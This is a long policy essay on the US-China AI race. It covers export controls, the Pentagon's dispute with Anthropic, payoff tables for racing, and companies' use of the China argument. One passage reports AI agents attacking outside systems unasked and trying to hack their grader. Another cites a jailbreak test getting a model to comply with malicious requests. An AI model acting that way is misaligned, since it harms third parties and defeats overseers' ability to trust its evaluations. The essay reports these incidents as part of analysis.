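In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI, meaning AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, was plausible by 2027, and that far more capable systems would soon follow. He argued that whoever had those systems first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. He wanted American labs to protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and he expected the US government to eventually take over AGI development. He also made the safety argument that Anthropic later used, that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down at dangerous moments without losing it.

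That October, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries in return for their support. Amodei hoped that even hostile governments would eventually decide that accepting this offer was better than competing. Anthropic's 2026 paper keeps the chip controls and the goal of a democratic lead but has much less about sharing the benefits.

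The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, compared AI to the space race. It promised lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and power plants, and exports of American chips and models to allies. It also called for better enforcement of export controls. Amodei had written about a coalition of democracies, but the plan was mainly about American dominance.

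### Selling chips to China, or refusing to

People who think America must stay ahead of China disagree about whether to sell it chips. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has argued that selling them will keep Chinese developers building on American technology and leave Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei with fewer customers to fund their research. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds.

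Anthropic answers that China was already spending enormous sums on its own chip industry before the controls began, so selling it chips now would not persuade it to stop. It quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. The executive's comments are useful evidence of how much Chinese firms want the chips, but weaker evidence about self-sufficiency, because a company that wants to import chips has a strong incentive to tell its own government that imports do no harm.

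Both camps accept that China would build powerful AI if it could and that this would be bad. They disagree about the prevention premise, that is, about which American policy would hold China back, so agreeing that the US must beat China does not settle whether it should sell China chips.

### How the CCP uses AI

The strongest evidence that the CCP would use AI badly comes from its own territory. In Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, police combined face recognition, biometric records, phone searches and checkpoint reports in one system. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that officers used and reported in 2019 that it flagged people for ordinary behaviour such as using too much electricity or seldom talking to their neighbours. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that the detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims there might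 amount to crimes against humanity. The system was still limited by its need for a very large police force to act on its alerts, and Anthropic thinks more capable AI would remove that limit.

Anthropic also holds that China's exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. But firms in democracies have sold such tools too. Governments used spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group against journalists and activists in many countries. Anthropic hopes that the leading models in its good scenario will be "shaped by democratic values", but democratic values at home have not stopped companies from selling surveillance tools to dictators.

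On safety, Anthropic points out that by 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, of a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, and the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models it was compared with. Chinese labs also often release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which lets anyone run a copy and remove its safeguards.

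These tests measure how readily a model will help a malicious user, but not how well its developer can control it. American companies had serious failures of control in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese labs may have had accidents that they did not report. But the published evidence that American labs are safer is mostly about misuse, so someone who worries more about losing control of AI should give it less weight.

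### Would a Chinese lead mean Chinese rule?

Germany governed Cameroon after it took the country, but China would not govern the United States or Brazil merely because it had better AI models. Anyone who argues that China would be a worse ruler therefore also has to explain how a lead in AI would give it power over other people.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He thinks the argument doesn't show how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Comparing only Washington and Beijing leaves out the possibility that neither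 would be in control. The powers made a similar mistake over the Congo in 1884, when they worried about one another and overlooked Leopold.

Specialists on China disagree about how much power over others its government wants. Rush Doshi argued in *The Long Game* (2021), largely from party documents, that China has a long-standing strategy to displace the United States, first in Asia and then worldwide. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan studied Chinese leaders' speeches and official writing for *What Does China Want?* (2025) and found a government with limited aims, concerned mostly with stability at home and its existing territorial claims. A defender of Anthropic's argument can reply that a government's aims may grow with its power, but this is equally true of the United States, which threatened its allies over Greenland in 2026.

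Taiwan is the clearest exception. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, so Taiwan's 23 million people have reason to fear actually being ruled by China.

ChinAI's newsletter essay *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the May paper's certainty to religious dogma and accuses Anthropic of refusing to consider contrary evidence. That charge is too harsh for the paper's discussion of chips, which answers two common objections to export controls. It is fairer for the comparison between the two governments, because the paper largely assumes that the American government would use a lead well.

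### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By the time the paper came out, Anthropic was suing the American government over what it might do with AI.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had to follow Anthropic's usage policy. The policy allowed it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

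In autumn 2025 the defence department demanded a contract that would let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to give way, or he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth made the designation and told defence contractors to stop doing business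 with the company.

The Pentagon denied that it wanted to do either of the things Anthropic had prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. For the government, the dispute was about who decides how the military uses AI. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the armed forces face too much uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic's own paper gives some support to this view, since it says that responsibility for AI "should rest with democratically elected governments", and Anthropic was refusing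 full control to an elected government that claimed this responsibility.

The government had relied on two different laws, so the case went to two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and wrote that it had wanted to make "a public example" of the company. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". According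 to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of court cases, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

The dispute supports the worse-ruler premise in one respect. A company publicly refused the armed forces, sued the president's administration and won in one of two courts. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same. Americans, unlike people in China, have courts, a free press and elections to restrain a government with powerful AI.

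But the case also shows that these restraints might do little in practice. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons depended on one company's contract, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The appeals court was willing to let the government punish the company that did. Anthropic's argument about repression also applies to the United States. If AI lets a government do without human enforcers, an American president would no longer depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Amodei recognises this danger, and his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) calls for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies", as Judge Lin's order records.

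### Worse for Americans, for Chinese citizens and for everyone else

For Americans, a Chinese lead would almost certainly be worse than an American one. They cannot vote out the CCP or sue it, and Chinese hackers already target their infrastructure. With an American lead, the danger is that their own government will use AI against them, but they have some means to resist that, including votes and lawsuits.

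Chinese citizens would gain much less from an American lead than the argument suggests, because the CCP would still rule them. In Anthropic's good scenario, China gets the equivalent of a 2028 model in 2029 or 2030, so if such a model makes automated repression possible, the lead delays it by a year or two. The lead could do more if the United States used its leverage to win concessions on human rights, but the leverage the paper mentions is over AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Anthropic writes that it does not seek to undermine the interests of the Chinese people, and it may well mean this, but export controls might also slow the arrival of new medicines and other benefits of AI in China.

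It is harder to judge whether an American lead would be better for the rest of the world. If China led, more governments might buy Chinese surveillance systems, and some would depend on Beijing for data centres and models, but many of the same governments would depend on Washington if America led. The two restrictions that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon would not help people in those countries much. The one on surveillance protected only Americans, and the policy expressly allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. Kenyans and Danes also cannot vote in American elections, and they have far weaker claims in American courts than Americans do.

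A Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025 asked people whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The median was 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. People in these countries thus tended to prefer the United States to China, as Anthropic would expect, but not by much, and in most of the countries neither had the trust of a majority. The survey took place before the dispute over Greenland, and trusting a government to regulate AI is not the same as wanting it to dominate the technology. Still, it is one of the few pieces of evidence from the people concerned. The Basotho and Tswana leaders who asked for British protection had seen both possible rulers up close and chosen one. Most countries today have made no such request, and in Anthropic's good scenario every leading lab would be in a country where their citizens cannot vote.

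### Slowing down while staying ahead

In 2026 some advocates of a lead over China also began to argue for slowing down. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI labs, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

Amodei set out his plan in September, in the essay that described the attack by OpenAI's agents. His two reasons for changing course were that attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. He wanted companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, democracies to agree on limits to the speed of progress, and the United States to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon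 Musk of SpaceX later endorsed the essay.

Amodei kept the China argument. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips to China and crack down on smuggling. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei was asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down and widen the American lead. On the American side, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, shared Amodei's fear of China but concluded that America should not slow down at all.

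A simple calculation shows why Amodei wants the slowdown and the chip controls together. Suppose that American labs delay reaching some dangerous level of capability by 18 months, and that Chinese labs are 6 months behind and do not slow down. The Chinese labs then get there a year before the Americans. If the American lead is 24 months instead, the Americans still get there 6 months earlier. Anthropic estimated that the American lead in May was "at least several months", so a slowdown of a year or two could easily have used it up.

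The calculation assumes that Chinese labs would progress just as fast without American models to learn from. If they depend on distillation as heavily as Anthropic says, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the United States could slow down for longer than these figures suggest and still keep its lead. Anthropic's evidence for export controls and distillation limits is therefore also some evidence that a slowdown is less risky than critics of slowing down think.

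Amodei still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a modest measure that does not limit what either country builds, but it shows that the two governments could agree on something about AI safety before either had the commanding lead that Anthropic thought would make agreement easiest.

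On 6 December Amodei wrote that the American industry should pause only as part of a global pause that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought it more realistic that democracies would constrain China through export and security controls, and that China would limit its own development because AI also threatened the CCP's hold on power. If he is right, the Chinese government has its own reason to hold back, which people who make the forestalling argument usually leave out.

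## Whether China is racing, and what American racing does to China

Americans who talk about an AI race with China may be making any of three claims:

1. China competes in AI. Its companies build and sell AI models, and its government helps them because it wants economic growth and independence from American technology.
2. China races to AGI. It puts reaching AGI before the United States ahead of its other aims for AI, including safety.
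3. China seeks a decisive strategic advantage. It wants AGI so that it can dominate every other country.

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count a country as racing only if it makes its decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI first. By that test, a country can compete hard without racing, as Germany and Japan do in cars.

### What the Chinese government is doing

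The government's main AI policy is the AI+ initiative, which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in August 2025. It calls for the use of AI in science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. It sets adoption targets of more than 70% for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no target for building AGI. The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) also emphasizes spreading AI through the economy.

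China's scarce advanced chips are spread among Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others, and local governments have built data centres all over the country, many of which stood largely idle in early 2025. If Chinese leaders thought that AGI would arrive within a few years and decide who dominates the world, they would probably gather the chips into one or two projects. China also spends much less on AI than the United States. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that Chinese companies and government bodies would invest $84–98 billion in AI that year. Amazon alone expected to spend about $125 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres.

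Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying American chips. After Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025, Chinese officials held up the imports. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that the two governments were still at an impasse in May 2026. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would surely have taken the chips, but one preparing for a contest of several decades might refuse them, accepting weaker models now in return for a chip industry that Washington can't cut off. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should mobilise the whole nation to become self-reliant in AI chips and software. That goal fits the longer contest better.

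### What Chinese companies and the army are doing

Several Chinese laboratories say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that this was his company's goal. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

These companies have tried hard to keep up. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central guess. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models.

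The Chinese army is buying AI too. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. The American armed forces also buy a lot of AI, so the contracts are better evidence of military competition than of a plan for world domination.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the picture of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He based this on public statements and on where money and computing power were going. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion with approval. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that in a real race governments would invest far more, researchers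 would not move freely between countries, and companies would not publish their models' weights.

Some of those signs have weakened. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. A secret state project would leave little trace in speeches and published budgets, but it would need a very large number of chips, which are hard to hide in a country short of them. On the public evidence, China competes in AI and some of its companies are trying to reach AGI quickly, but there is little sign that the state is racing to AGI, and less that it is seeking a decisive strategic advantage.

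But China could follow at its own pace and still build AGI if America held back, which is all the rival premise requires. If American laboratories stopped tomorrow, Alibaba and DeepSeek would have no obvious reason to stop too, although they would progress more slowly without American models to learn from. Assuming they would stop because Beijing isn't racing would be similar to Lord Derby's mistake in 1883, when he assumed that no Germans were planning a colony in New Guinea because the government in Berlin had no plan for one. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence matters more for how much time America has and whether China might agree to limits. If Beijing isn't racing, the United States can stay ahead at a slower pace, and an agreement is easier to imagine.

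### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models fell during 2026. In June, Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6% behind in performance, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A model from the Chinese company Zhipu had just topped a global ranking for coding by AI agents. In October the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

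Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimates that Chinese models with published weights are four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had found an average lag of seven months since 2023. By late November, it was unclear whether the lag was shrinking or growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, still-maturing chip systems and a crackdown on distillation.

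The same gap in test scores can represent a short or long lag, depending on how fast scores are rising. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some test, the best Chinese model scores 94, and scores are rising by two points a month. China is then three months behind. If the test is nearly exhausted and scores rise by only half a point a month, the same six-point gap is a lag of a year. A shrinking percentage gap may mean that China is catching up, or that the tests have become too easy to separate the best models. The comparisons also depend on which models the testers can use, and American companies have held back some of their strongest, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A lag of four to nine months seems a reasonable reading of the published estimates.

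The gap in compute is much larger. A study of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their sample and China about 15%. The sample covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, and Chinese owners may have been more secretive than American ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and about 2% in 2027.

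China is only months behind despite having much less compute, partly because it has the advantages of a follower. A follower knows which methods worked, can learn from the leader's published research and its models' answers, and can skip the leader's failed experiments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that each further improvement at the frontier takes more compute and data than the last, which makes catching up easier than pulling ahead. These advantages help China stay close, but most would not help it overtake. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then a leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%, and said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute.

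### A table for the race

The prevention premise says that American speed stops China instead of provoking it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine it with a small table of payoffs. Their first version is a reconstruction of how supporters of racing see the situation. With the United States and China as the two players, and the American payoff first in each cell, it looks like this:

| | China holds back | China races |
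|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| America races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, America gets a payoff of 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If China races, America gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore America's best choice whatever China does, and since the payoffs are symmetrical, it is also China's. Both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In such a situation, learning what the rival intends would not change what either side should do.

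The table leaves out any harm that racing does to everyone. Suppose that whenever at least one country races, both suffer a loss L, because a hurried developer is more likely to lose control of its AI or to set off a war. Subtract L from both payoffs in every cell except the one where both hold back. If China holds back, America now gets 3 for holding back and 4 − L for racing, so holding back is better once L exceeds 1. If China races, America gets 0 − L for holding back and 2 − L for racing, so racing is still better by 2, however large L is. With L = 2, the table becomes:

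| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| America races | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

Each country now does best by copying the other. Two outcomes are stable, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and which of them comes about depends on what each government believes about the other. Let q be the chance, in America's eyes, that China will race. Holding back gives America an expected 3(1 − q) − Lq, and racing gives it (4 − L)(1 − q) + (2 − L)q. Holding back is better if

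q < (L − 1) / (L + 1).

With L = 2, America should hold back only if it thinks the chance of China racing is below a third. With L = 5, the threshold rises to two-thirds. If L is 2 but American officials think Chinese domination would be so terrible that a country that holds back while its rival races starts from −10 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 1 in 13, about 8%. A country that is very afraid of its rival's rule will race on a slight suspicion that the other is racing, and so will the rival if it is equally afraid.

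This is an illustration, and the thresholds come from invented numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their payoffs matters. The illustration also reduces many decisions about chips, safety rules and research to a single choice.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar result by another route. First they lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race, because of the dangers. Then they lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because they doubt that reaching AGI first would bring a decisive strategic advantage. A country might need to be many generations of models ahead to dominate the others, and before then spies could steal its model or saboteurs could attack its data centres. Finally they raise the payoff from 3 to 5 when both hold back, to reflect the benefits of cooperation.

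That last change matters a good deal because, without it, racing never leaves a country worse off. If its rival holds back, the country gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it does better by racing too. Someone who doubts that China would keep an agreement will not accept the payoff of 5. The version with a shared loss works without the extra benefit, but only if the danger is serious even when just one country is racing.

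Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to think the risk from racing is serious. If AI develops twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a company that has already decided it must keep going. Even an AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could help a small group seize power, or frighten a rival into attacking first.

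They take no position on whether a country should race if it were certain that its rival would. Racing could still be a mistake if a second racer greatly increased the danger, because human extinction would be worse than Chinese domination. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a government can affect what its rival does.

### Does American racing make China race?

In the revised table, anything that convinces Beijing that America is racing gives it a reason to race too. The Trump administration called its AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Rendall and colleagues quote the president's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese officials who take such statements literally would raise their own estimate of q. German traders reacted in much the same way when Australians demanded New Guinea, and asked Berlin to act first.

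So far there is more theory than evidence that American racing is pushing China to race. In 2017, five years before the first broad American controls on AI chips, China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, so it had its own reasons to compete. Its policies after the controls were mostly about making chips at home, and its AI+ initiative, which came out a month after *Winning the Race*, concentrated on adoption. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold.

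They name three dangers of a race. The first is losing it, since at most one country can win and it may not be the United States. The second is war. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and because AI is harder to count than missiles, both sides might overestimate their own strength. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, perhaps by striking data centres. Taiwan, which China already claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The third danger is losing control of AI altogether. Leaders may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely but would also make them less careful about losing control.

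That danger is new, because in earlier arms races the weapons had no aims of their own. A race would leave less time for making AI safe, encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to help each other. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials afraid of falling behind might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control".

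The best reply to this is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that a comfortable lead gives a country time to slow down for safety. He thought the United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a strong position.

Rendall and colleagues answer that this requires China to watch America approach superintelligence without attacking. China would then have to accept American terms, or America would have to disarm it with tolerable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

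These are good objections to a race for dominance, but they are weaker against Amodei's proposal to combine chip controls with a slowdown. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the racing view as having two priorities, to avoid slowing oneself down and to slow down the rival. Amodei's plan keeps only the second. It would reduce the pressure on American developers to take risks. But Chinese officials may notice the chip controls much more than the American restraint, and conclude that the United States is still racing.

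### Have export controls slowed China or spurred it?

There is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese laboratories. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. The low compute figures and the smuggling are further evidence, since few people would risk smuggling chips if Chinese substitutes were nearly as good.

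The controls also helped Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Chinese developers learned to work with fewer resources, and by mid-2026 their approach was leaner than the Americans', according to Bloomberg Intelligence, though this may have reduced performance. In May 2024 China set up a third national chip fund worth about $47 billion. But it had started the first in 2014 and set a goal in 2015 of making most of its own chips, so the controls strengthened an existing policy.

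It is hard to say how large either effect was. The gap between the two countries' models narrowed in the first half of 2026 while chip controls were in force, but the controls had large holes. Nvidia sold weaker versions of its chips legally, smugglers brought in others, and Chinese companies rented computing power abroad. Nobody knows how close Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips, so the narrowing does not show that the controls failed. If the gap is now widening, as Ahmed suggests it may be, chip controls and the crackdown on distillation are both plausible causes, and their effects will be hard to separate.

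I expect the controls to slow China's laboratories while its chip industry tries to catch up, and to matter less if it succeeds, though the figures can't prove this.

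## Who uses the China argument in American AI policy and what they gain

Since 2017, American technology companies have cited China when asking for public money, military contracts, lighter regulation, free use of copyrighted works, and both tighter and looser limits on chip sales. *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces this history. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer by one of the four, draws on the study. It follows the argument through newspaper advertisements, policy submissions and congressional hearings, and compares it with what each speaker wanted.

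A history like this can show who gained from the argument, but not how often the same companies lobbied without mentioning China. Transformer also discloses a connection to the dispute through its main funder, Coefficient Giving, which has close links with Anthropic and has funded research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's policy on chips.

Nearly everyone in this history stood to gain something, so the other two signs of self-serving use are more informative. They are whether the speakers tried to find out what China was doing and whether they kept their conclusion when the facts changed.

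### Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project", 2017

The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Sam Altman began telling American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. According to Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, officials asked Altman for his source and he answered, "I've heard things". One official looked into the claim and concluded, "It was just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme.

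These accounts all depend on one magazine investigation, and they don't name the official. China did publish a plan that year to lead the world in AI, but it covered AI in general, whereas Altman was describing a crash programme to build AGI. When the British government asked McIlwraith in 1883 what he knew about German plans for New Guinea, he could at least name a ship. OpenAI did not get the billions it wanted from the US government, and later raised them from Microsoft and other investors.

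Landymore also describes a plan to raise money that OpenAI's leaders discussed in 2017. Page Hedley, the company's ethics adviser, had suggested an international body to prevent an arms race. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, talked instead about playing powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then the policy director, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country had to fund the company, which "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit.

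### Zuckerberg on face recognition, 2018

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, testified before the Senate in April 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica improperly obtained data on up to 87 million users. He said he would welcome regulation "if it's the right regulation" (CNN, *Lawmakers Grill Facebook CEO On Massive Data Scandal*, 2018). When Senator Orrin Hatch asked what kind would not help, Zuckerberg replied that companies should get special consent for face recognition, but that Americans had to be free to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", according to VentureBeat.

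He had better evidence than Altman. SenseTime, a Chinese face recognition company, had just raised $600 million, and its competitor Face++ had beaten Google, Facebook and Microsoft at a computer vision contest the year before. VentureBeat thought his assessment looked reasonable, but explained that these companies were doing so well because they worked with the Chinese government, which had a face database covering its 1.3 billion citizens. Americans might reasonably decide that they did not want to lead in face recognition if it required such a database.

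Congress did not pass a general privacy law. In November 2021 Facebook itself shut down the face recognition system on its social network because of public concern about the technology, and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. Facebook still had Chinese competitors. Zuckerberg may have changed his mind in three years, but competition with China seems to have been a stronger reason to avoid rules on face recognition than to keep using it.

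### Contracts with the Pentagon

Companies that sell AI to the armed forces have used the China argument to call for bigger military budgets. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Transformer notes that Scale AI won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and that the software company Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

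Wang's figure may have been right for some category of government spending, but if private investment counts, American spending was far larger by 2025. The Pentagon would have bought more AI in those years even without lobbying, because the technology was improving quickly and armies everywhere were buying it.

Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry to earlier interest groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison seems fair, because members of Congress cannot easily check claims about secret Chinese research or about how much a regulation would slow a laboratory. They often have to ask the companies, which are the best informed on many of these questions.

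### The campaign against SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them, mainly models that cost more than $100 million to train. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill. Transformer quotes the site's warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

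That would have been true only if the tests had slowed American laboratories by more than their lead over China. Legislators needed that calculation, though a campaign website was unlikely to include it. Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had argued in an essay against AI safety regulation that Chinese dominance was the greatest risk of AI. Even if he was right, this bill would not necessarily have made Chinese dominance more likely.

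When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, so the veto is weak evidence that the China argument persuaded him. Anthropic, which was just as worried about a Chinese lead, had told him that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The next year California passed a milder law, SB 53, which mostly requires the largest developers to disclose their safety policies and report serious incidents.

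### OpenAI's requests to the Trump administration

In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) replied in March with five sets of proposals and gave China as a reason for every one:

| What OpenAI wanted | Why, with regard to China |
|---|---|
| Protection from state laws such as SB 1047 | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones |
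| Easier chip exports to friendly countries, with strict controls kept on China | Other countries should build on American AI, and Huawei's chips should be banned |
| The right to train AI on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use those works anyway |
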